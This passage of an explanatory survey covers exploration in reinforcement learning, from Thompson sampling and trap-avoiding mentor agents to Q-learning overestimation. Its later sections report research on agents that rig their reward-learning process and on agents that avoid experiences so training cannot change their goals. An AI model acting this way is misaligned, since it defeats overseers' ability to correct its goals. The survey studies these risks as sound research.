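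Lattimore and Hutter extend the negative result beyond Bayesian agents by proving that, at least with a computable discount rule, no deterministic policy can make the gap shrink to zero in every computable environment. In one environment, "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0, so a policy whose gap shrinks to zero must eventually stop playing long stretches of "down". A second environment adds a hidden rule under which a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. The policy never plays the full stretch, so it never finds the reward, and the gap stays at 0.25 or more.

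### Adding exploration with Thompson sampling

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own beliefs recommend. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapt Thompson sampling from bandit problems to this setting. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
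2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one "effective horizon", which is long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

If each step's reward counts 99% as much as the previous one's, an effective horizon that covers 99% of the total weight on future rewards is 459 steps. Committing to a policy for this long lets the agent discover rewards that appear only after many steps.

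The two-button example shows how Thompson sampling can break a dogmatic belief. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/11 to the right button giving a reward of 1, and probability 10/11 to it leading to zero reward forever. The left button gives 0.2. A Bayesian planner always presses left. Thompson sampling draws the favourable possibility about once in 11 draws, and then presses right. The probability that it has never done so after 50 draws is (10/11)⁵⁰, or about 0.9%. A single press reveals which possibility is true, but if the threat is real, the agent receives zero reward from then on.

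Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. For every environment to which the prior gives positive weight, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value shrinks to zero. Leike explains the idea by dividing the environments that the agent might draw into three groups:

- Some have a best policy that also works nearly as well in the true environment, so drawing them does little harm.
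- Some promise more reward than the true environment can give. Following their advice leads to disappointment, which lowers their weight.
- Some promise too little. Their own best policies may never expose the mistake, just as a decoy does not expose itself to a greedy learner. But when the agent draws an environment from the first group instead, it earns more than the pessimistic environments predicted, and they lose weight.

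The true environment belongs to the first group and never loses all its weight, so the agent always has some chance of drawing it. Leike notes that this argument is fairly easy to make precise for deterministic environments. When rewards are random, a disappointing result may just be bad luck, and the published proof uses a different argument.

### What the guarantee leaves out

There are several versions of asymptotic optimality, and they allow different kinds of mistakes.

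| Version | What shrinks to zero | Results for general environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 | Impossible for deterministic policies; Thompson sampling does not achieve it |
| In mean | The expected gap | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 | AIXI does not achieve it; BayesExp does if its planning horizon grows slowly enough |

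Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent behaves like AIXI except during periods when it seeks as much information as possible. Thompson sampling and BayesExp may both make serious mistakes infinitely often, but the probability that Thompson sampling makes one at a given step approaches zero over time, as does the share of time BayesExp spends on them.

The theorem also does not establish how long learning takes. Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for such a broad class of environments. Hutter had warned in his 2000 report that theorems about learning in the limit are often too weak to be useful in practice.

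Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward when a safe option is nearly as good as the best one. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward slightly less than 1. Among n other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. With n = 100 and a safe reward of 0.999, a Bayesian planner with a suitable discount rate takes the safe arm and loses 0.1 over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling never picks the safe arm, because that arm is not the best in any environment it might sample. It tries about 50 other arms on average and loses about 50. The planner loses only 0.001 per round, so its total loss would take about 50,000 rounds to reach 50.

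The gap also compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal because no policy could do any better there. Regret compares the agent with the best policy from the start. To show that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, Leike and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from mistakes, so that even after following the worst policy for a long time, it can regain almost all of the achievable value by switching to the best one. They also need conditions on how the agent discounts the future.

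Finally, the proof requires the true environment to be among those the agent considers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Garrabrant, objects that a physical agent is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. The world also contains the agent, which causes further problems when the agent reasons about its own choices.

### The five-and-ten problem

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment. *Embedded Agency* uses a simple choice to show what can go wrong without this separation. An agent may take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and searches for proofs about what each action would bring. Consider the statement:

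"If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0."

The agent's program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of this statement, and otherwise takes the $10 by default. The statement looks plainly false, but the agent can prove it:

1. Suppose a proof of the statement exists. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
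3. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent can establish this by examining its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. As with lock-in, it avoids the better option because of a bad prediction that it never tests. Here the prediction comes from a valid deduction rather than unlucky data, and giving the agent more time to think doesn't help.

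The result depends on how the agent searches for proofs. An agent that tries short proofs first and accepts any proof about the two payoffs will take the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if the situation is harder to analyse, a misleading proof may be shorter than the correct one.

A little uncertainty about its own behaviour may not help the agent either. Suppose it almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because it associates that action with being damaged. This expectation gives no information about what an undamaged agent would find on the right.

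### Random exploration and its limits

*Embedded Agency* considers a more direct remedy, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability. In the five-and-ten problem, it would sometimes take the $10 and see that it received $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore the results when making ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is to make the agent choose a different action whenever it becomes too certain of what it will do.

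Exploration can still mislead an agent if other people respond to its policy. In an example from the same survey, the agent applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. Suppose the job pays $100 a day and a theft adds $300. If the agent steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may still hire it, and its records will show an average of $400 on days with a theft and $100 on other days. If it concludes that it should always steal, the interviewer will see this and not hire it, so it will earn nothing. The records are accurate for unpredictable thefts but do not show how much the agent would earn under a policy of stealing.

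In other cases, the agent cannot even complete the experiment. This problem, known as stuck exploration, appears in a repeated version of the thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller in the desert and offers a ride to town for $100, payable on arrival. The driver can predict perfectly whether the traveller will pay, and leaves behind anyone who won't. Being left behind is not fatal, but it is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000.

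An agent that has always paid decides to test what happens if it refuses to pay the next time it reaches town. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. Because the agent hasn't reached town, it still plans to refuse in the next round, so the driver leaves it behind again. It never carries out the test, and it loses $1,000 in every round instead of $100.

The agent can escape by letting a separate random draw decide whether to explore in each round. If it plans to refuse payment in 1% of rounds, its average cost is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $109. Even then, it never observes what happens when it refuses to pay in town, because the driver leaves it behind in those rounds. To understand its situation, it has to notice that its plans affect whether the driver takes it. An agent like AIXI cannot directly represent this effect, because it models its actions as separate from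 the environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the AIXI framework to agents that can represent such links. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they can treat a choice as evidence about how others will behave. If two copies of such an agent must choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, each can infer that the other will probably make the same choice, which gives both a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents eventually behave almost optimally given their own beliefs, provided that their priors give the true universe positive weight. In the equilibrium the agents reach, an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong.

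## Whether a safe agent should explore

Exploration can correct an agent's mistakes only if the agent survives it. In most of the models discussed so far, a bad choice loses the learner some reward, and it can then choose again. Real environments also contain traps, situations that an agent cannot leave, such as its own destruction or a permanent loss of reward. An agent that doesn't explore may never correct a wrong estimate of a good action, but one that explores enough to rule this out will also try harmful actions.

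*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a two-action example to show that no learning rule can solve this problem unaided. In one world, action a always gives a reward of 1, while action b leads to a state where the agent receives 0 forever. In a second world, the actions are swapped. The agent has to act before it has any data about which world it is in, and each action is a permanent mistake in one of them. Any algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds.

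Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assumption. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each one, or evaluate each episode only from the position where earlier ones left the agent. Kosoy points out that algorithms whose guarantees of this kind cover general enough environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

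### A safe button, a better button and a trap

Suppose an agent has three buttons and 100 rounds. The first button pays 0.5 per round. One of the other two pays 0.8 per round, and the remaining one destroys the agent, which then earns nothing more. The agent knows all this except which of the last two buttons is which.

If the bad button only gave a reward of 0, exploring would lose little reward. The agent could press one of the unknown buttons at random, learn from the result which was better, and earn 79.6 on average. With the trap, the same trial ends half of all runs and lowers the average to 40.

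Four kinds of learner treat the unknown buttons differently:

- The greedy learner rates each unknown button at its expected reward, 0.4, and stays with the safe one.
- The optimistic learner rates both at 0.8 and presses one.
- The pessimistic learner rates both at 0, the worst possibility it takes seriously, and stays with the safe one.
- The fourth learner asks a human to press a button for it and watches the result. The human never presses the trap, presses the better button 20% of the time, and otherwise presses the safe one. Each question costs 1. On average, the learner needs five questions to find the better button.

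The table also covers a second case, in which the agent starts with a hint about which button is better. The hint is right 90% of the time.

| Learner | Average reward, no hint | Runs ending in the trap, no hint | Average reward, with hint | Runs ending in the trap, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50 | 0% | 72 | 10% |
| Optimistic | 40 | 50% | 72 | 10% |
| Pessimistic | 50 | 0% | 50 | 0% |
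| Asks a human | 73.8 | 0% | 73.8 | 0% |

Without the hint, the greedy learner is safe only because its value estimate happens to be highest for the safe button. With the hint, it rates the suggested button at 0.72 and takes the risk. Planning ahead would not change its choice in either case, because an agent that discovers the trap can no longer use what it has learned.

Asking the human has the highest average here, but the result depends on which buttons the human presses. If the human pressed the trap button 1% of the time when asked, nearly 5% of runs would end in the trap. A human who pressed only the safe button would teach the agent nothing about the other buttons.

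### Why thorough exploration ends badly

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best policy from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this modest-sounding requirement is dangerous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

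When applied to the event "the agent is destroyed", the theorem implies that either something destroys the agent, or the agent at some point permanently loses any recurring, recognizable opportunity to bring about its own destruction with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. Being unable to destroy itself would not handicap a chess program, but an agent acting in the physical world would have to lose a great many options before it could no longer destroy itself.

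The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever. Occasional maximum rewards are allowed. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some course of action only 50 times, although opportunities to try it keep arising.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the 51st attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
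3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, it therefore keeps passing up a value of 1, while the no-heaven assumption keeps its own value below that.
4. The gap does not shrink to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. An agent that is asymptotically optimal everywhere must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often.
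5. If one of these courses destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% per attempt, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. With infinitely many attempts, it falls to zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose gap shrinks only on average over time. The result covers Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which explore more than AIXI does. These agents try everything even in environments that violate the no-heaven assumption.

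The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, so an agent could do useful work for a long time first. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great deal, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

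In view of this theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable, because further exploration may not be worth the risk.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or an existing program that its developers trust. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or about the mentor's behaviour. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of handing over control shrinks to zero.

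Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because its mentor knew where every trap was.

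Mentee's guarantee covers performance but not safety. The mentor makes Mentee's exploration safe, but Mentee may still choose a fatal action itself because it wrongly expects a high reward. The greedy learner makes the same mistake when the hint about the buttons is wrong.

### Pessimism about actions without precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious in its own choices as well. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until together they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case among these models. With β = 0.95 and a hint that is 90% reliable, the agent would consider that the hint might be wrong, so it would stay with the safe button. If the hint were 99% reliable, the agent would ignore that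 possibility and press the suggested button.

Pessimism alone would lock the agent in, as it does in bandit problems, so the agent also needs a mentor. At every step, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were correct. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount.

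In the button example without a hint, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. Suppose it draws a mentor who presses the better button, which is worth 0.8, and the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability (0.8 − 0.5)/2, or 15%. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that it asks less and less often. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause E is at most

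(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where μ_E is a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is the prior weight of that model.

The proof uses the same threat of zero reward as the dogmatic prior. No observation can count against μ_E until E happens, so μ_E stays among the models the agent considers if β is high enough. Every action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either finds a better action or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E or even recognize it when it happens, but the agent's models must be rich enough to compute whether it has occurred.

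This protection has several costs:

- The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the probability of E below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. A long period in which the mentor makes every choice can raise this weight. At a weight of 1%, β = 0.9999 is enough.
- The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. The agent will probably not be the first to do something new and useful either.
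- The mentor may cause E. The agent is only as safe as the mentor in the steps that the mentor controls.
- The agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of models, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long learning takes.

Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good. Their own agent avoids some of this harm because it ignores the least probable models. It can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

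### How much help an agent needs

Kosoy's approach also lets an agent hand over decisions to an advisor, but it gives a rate at which the agent learns and compares the agent with the best possible policy instead of the mentor's. These results require stronger assumptions. The numbers of states, actions and hypotheses must be finite. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

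The agent's hypotheses describe both the environment and the advisor. The agent chooses actions by a form of Thompson sampling, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The advisor's willingness to take an action is thus evidence that the action is safe.

For an agent that plans about H rounds ahead, total regret is at most on the order of H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of H^(1/4). If H is 100 million, these expressions give 1 million units of lost reward, or 1% of the maximum, and 100 delegations. However, they omit factors that can be large. For example, the regret bound also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With only ten hypotheses, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss for horizons below 1 million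 rounds, even if every other factor equals 1.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can reliably recognize the danger, because it interferes least with the agent. But they doubt that mentors can always recognize it in complex environments. A person may never carry out a long, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and may also fail to recognize the sequence when an agent begins it.

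Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent has to ask for help. In their model, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. A risk of 0.1% per round leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking throughout or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

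Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Its total regret and its rate of questions both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that this is a stricter target than sublinear regret, which only requires the average regret per round to approach zero. The stricter target is needed when regret measures irreversible damage.

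*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers a learner that has nobody to ask for help but can abstain when an action might cause irreparable harm. It proves two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits, and gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret when situations are drawn from a fixed distribution.

A cautious agent also gets less reward when danger is rare. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports tests with two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order, in a world that may be safe or risky. The cautious agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case. When only 1% of worlds were risky, it had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents, whether they chose greedily or by Thompson sampling.

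### Learning what people want

In these models, the agent knows what counts as reward. An agent that also has to learn this from people can stop asking too soon. Suppose an assistant serves a user one drink a day and is 80% sure that the user prefers tea to coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, asking a question subtracts 0.3, and the user drinks either without comment. On the first day, serving tea has an expected value of 0.8, while asking first has a value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A greedy assistant therefore serves tea. It learns nothing from the user's silence, so it makes the same choice every day.

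An assistant that planned for 100 days would ask, because asking loses 0.3 and gains an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20. But if it were 99.9% sure that the user prefers tea, the expected gain would be only 0.1, less than the 0.3 loss, so it would never ask. If the user actually prefers coffee, the assistant's false confidence would make its mistake permanent.

The assistant would at least benefit from a correct answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that may prefer one answer to another because they will be judged by whatever reward function they end up learning. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because the banker's goal is easier to achieve. The child's influence over its goal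 depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | None; the child only discovers a fact | Uninfluenceable |
| "Banker" or "doctor" at random, independently of each other | Changes the goal in some cases, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
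| The mother "banker", the father "doctor", and the child knows this | Decides the goal | Riggable |

Formally, a process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function it will learn. An agent with such a process may accept a loss under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both goals. The child still asks her, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Conversely, every riggable process has some reassignment of its reward functions that would lead the agent to accept one.

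They also trained agents on a small grid with money one step up from the start and a stethoscope one step down. The father stood one step to the left and the mother two steps to the right. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared the standard agent with one that pursued whatever goal she would name if asked.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent did not ask. Until it asked, its score gave equal weight to both goals, so the money was worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have fixed its goal as "doctor" and reduced its score to less than 1. It took the money without asking and earned −0.1 by the correct measure, although 0.9 was available. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to ask, although it could already predict her answer, and this reduced its reward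 from 9.9 to 9.5.

The refusal to ask resembles lock-in, since the agent avoids information that would correct its behaviour. But a greedy bandit learner doesn't know how much reward the better arm would give, while this agent avoids the answer because it can predict what it would be. Encouraging the agent to value information would not remove its incentive to avoid asking.

Unriggable processes can also go wrong. When the parents answered independently, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the agent that asked her. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and before the toss the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. Each goal is still assigned with probability one half, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose.

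Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the goal on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that would have been written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but this would not change its goal. Their method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must decide in advance what counts as an answer and who counts as a parent. If people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so keeping the process open to correction conflicts with protecting it from the agent.

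### Avoiding experiences that would change the agent's goals

An agent may also avoid an experience because it foresees that the experience would change its goals. This argument arose in the debate about *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and these may serve a different goal.

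In one example from the debate, an agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry and has come to want raspberries. It faces a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If it ate the blueberry, training would shift its behaviour towards blueberries, and it would collect fewer raspberries in future. An agent that foresees this and judges the future by its present goal stays out of the maze. It never receives the reward of 100, so training never strengthens the pursuit of blueberries.

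People also avoid some kinds of exploration, such as experiments that could kill them. They do the same when they refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect it to change what they want. An agent with enough foresight to avoid traps might also use it to avoid changes to its goals, so developers cannot easily encourage one without the other.

Critics object that the example is inconsistent, because an agent that can predict the blueberry's effect on its training can also predict the reward of 100, and current planning algorithms would pursue it. Defenders answer that an agent with a model of the world can still choose between predicted futures using a learned value function, which need not match the reward. The critics reply that in efficient designs, planning also trains the value function, so predicting a high reward would raise the value of the plan that leads to it. The exchange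 included no experiment, and the answer probably depends on the agent's design.

Another objection is that avoiding a few places may not be enough. The strategy could work if reward and the agent's goal differ only in rare situations such as the maze. But an agent that learns from human ratings may earn a slightly higher rating on almost every task by thinking about what the rater will like. Training would then favour this way of thinking without any unusual exploration. Defenders respond that a small advantage in reward does not always decide what training produces, because other features of the algorithm can favour a different policy.

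The training method could reverse the prediction. If each reward strengthens the desire that led to it, an agent protects its love of raspberries by avoiding blueberries. If training instead compares whole policies at the end of each episode and keeps the most successful, the agent protects its goal by collecting blueberries, because a policy with low reward would be replaced. A language model that foresees its own training could face the same choice. Avoidance also fails if the developers supply the missing experience, for example by training the agent on data it did not choose.

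Even if deliberate avoidance works, it preserves bad goals as well as good ones. An agent that has learned the goal its developers intended could avoid situations in which a flaw in the reward would corrupt that goal, but an agent that picked up a wrong goal early in training could also avoid the situations that would have corrected it. Both agents would avoid the maze, so the developers could not tell from this behaviour alone which kind they had.

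## Experiments with agents that learn values by trial and error

In a bandit problem, a greedy learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them. The correction can be much slower when actions also lead to new situations. The learner then has to estimate later rewards, and many algorithms do this by building estimates from other estimates. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is the best-known example.

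### How Q-learning overestimates

Q-learning keeps a value estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, where a state is a situation the agent can be in. The estimate covers all future reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. After each action, the agent updates its estimate in four steps:

1. It records the reward r and the new state s′.
2. It finds the highest value estimate among the actions available in s′.
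3. It multiplies this estimate by γ and adds r. The result is the target.
4. It moves Q(s, a) towards the target by a fraction α of the difference.

As a formula, this is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in s′. Updating estimates towards other estimates is known as bootstrapping. The maximum brings the optimizer's curse into every update, and the inflated estimate then enters the targets of the states that lead to s.

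Suppose s′ offers two actions with true values of 0.5 and 0, and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| Estimates of the two actions | Highest estimate | True value of the action with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 and −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
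| Mean | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The best action is worth 0.5, but Q-learning would use 0.875 on average. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) addresses this overestimate by keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, and updating only one of them, chosen at random, with each experience. To update A, the agent finds the best action in s′ according to A but takes that action's value from B. Because B is based on different experiences, its errors do not depend on which action is rated highest in A. In the example, the value from B averages 0.375. This is slightly too low, because the action rated highest in A is sometimes the worse one, but the error is a third as large as Q-learning's.

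Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The player could choose among 170 bets of $1, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so a greedy player would have kept gambling. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster.

Every roulette bet had the same large number of updates, so a lack of data was not the problem. Q-learning provably finds the true values eventually if it keeps trying every action in every state, but that can take extremely long. In this test, γ was 0.95 and the nth update had a learning rate α of 1/n. If all bets are overrated by the same amount, each target contains 95% of the overestimate. Ignoring noise, the overestimate then shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million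 times as many updates. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, the estimates were still between $9.58 and $9.64.

In a second test, an agent crossed a small grid, and every step before the goal gave a random reward of −12 or +10. Double Q-learning earned much more than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate. An agent's choices depend on how it ranks its actions, and the ranking can be right even if all the estimates are off. Van Hasselt also notes that Q-learning benefited from choosing its own actions in the grid, because it picked overrated actions more often than others, which can reduce the overestimates.

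### Double Q-learning with neural networks

A table of estimates is impractical for a video game, where nearly every screen is a different state. The DQN algorithm trains a neural network to estimate the values instead. It calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it replaces at regular intervals. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. Their modification, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value.

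The next table gives scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human player.

| | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 49 games | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Mean of 49 games | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% |
| Breakout | 1,327% | 1,240% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% |

In Asterix and one other game, DQN's scores fell during training just as its value estimates rose sharply, which suggests that the overestimates caused the drop. In Pong, however, DQN played optimally despite slight overestimates, and in several games Double DQN did worse than DQN.

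Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish Q-learning's overestimates from the deliberate optimism that helps bandit learners explore. Q-learning can overrate even actions it has tried many times, so its overestimates do not reliably lead it to explore where it has most to learn.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Double DQN's target network is an old copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two sets of estimates that supply each other's targets, as in the original double Q-learning. In their main design, both sets come from a single network and differ only in its final layer. This design reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and performed better than Double DQN in 47. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher.

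Using two completely separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but improved the score by only 23%. When each network also had its own store of experiences, overestimation fell again but performance became much worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve performance, because changes that make the estimates more independent can also make the networks harder to train.

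### Delusional bias

Q-learning can also go wrong without noise. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes delusional bias, an error that occurs when an update assumes a combination of choices that no policy available to the agent can make.

In their example, an agent starts at the first of four positions and can "go" or "stop". Going leads to the next position, and going from the fourth position earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping normally ends the episode with nothing. At the first position, stopping earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent straight to the fourth position. The agent has no separate estimate for each action. It calculates all its estimates from two adjustable numbers, x and y:

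| Position | Estimate for "stop" | Estimate for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0.8x |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8x |
| 3 | 0 | −x |
| 4 | y | −x |

The best policy would be to go every time and earn 2, but the agent cannot follow it because it goes from position 2 only if x is positive and from position 3 only if x is negative. The best policy it can follow stops at position 1 and goes from position 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The settings x = −2 and y = 0.5 produce this policy.

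Q-learning does not find the better policy. When x is negative, the estimate for going from position 3 is positive, and Q-learning uses it as the target for going from position 2. This pushes x upwards, even though the agent's policy cannot go from both positions. Lu and colleagues calculate that x settles at about −0.235 and y at about 0.279. With these values, the agent rates stopping at position 4 above going, so it earns only 0.3.

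This agent chose actions at random half of the time during training, so it kept trying the better action but still learned to avoid it. It had the data it needed, but its way of updating could not make good use of them. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning reaches the best available policy in this example if it skips the inconsistent updates. Their general solution stores several candidate values for each action, together with the policies under which each value is possible, and discards a value when no available policy fits it. They suggest only approximate versions of this method for large problems.

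### Learning from another agent's data

If acting on an overestimate corrects it, an agent that learns without acting should miss this correction. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with pairs of Double DQN agents. The active agent chose all the actions during training. The passive agent had the same kind of network and trained on the same data in the same order, but controlled the game only during tests. The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment on pairs of young animals, in which both animals saw the same things but only the one that steered developed adequate vision.

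The passive agent generally did much worse than the active one, as *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) had already reported. Across 57 Atari games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training.

Suppose the usual action in some state is worth 10 and a rare one is worth 2, but both agents rate the rare action at 12. The active agent takes it, gets 2, and lowers its estimate. The passive agent also takes it whenever it is in control, but does not learn from the result. Its training data contain mostly the usual action, so its estimate of 12 may never change. Underestimates differ from overestimates, as they do in bandit problems. Ostrovski and colleagues cite earlier work in which only exploration corrects underestimates.

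In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues made a copy of a trained agent and froze the original, which then only generated data. The copy continued to train on these data. It started with the same skill as the agent that produced them, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Further tests point to the data as a main cause:

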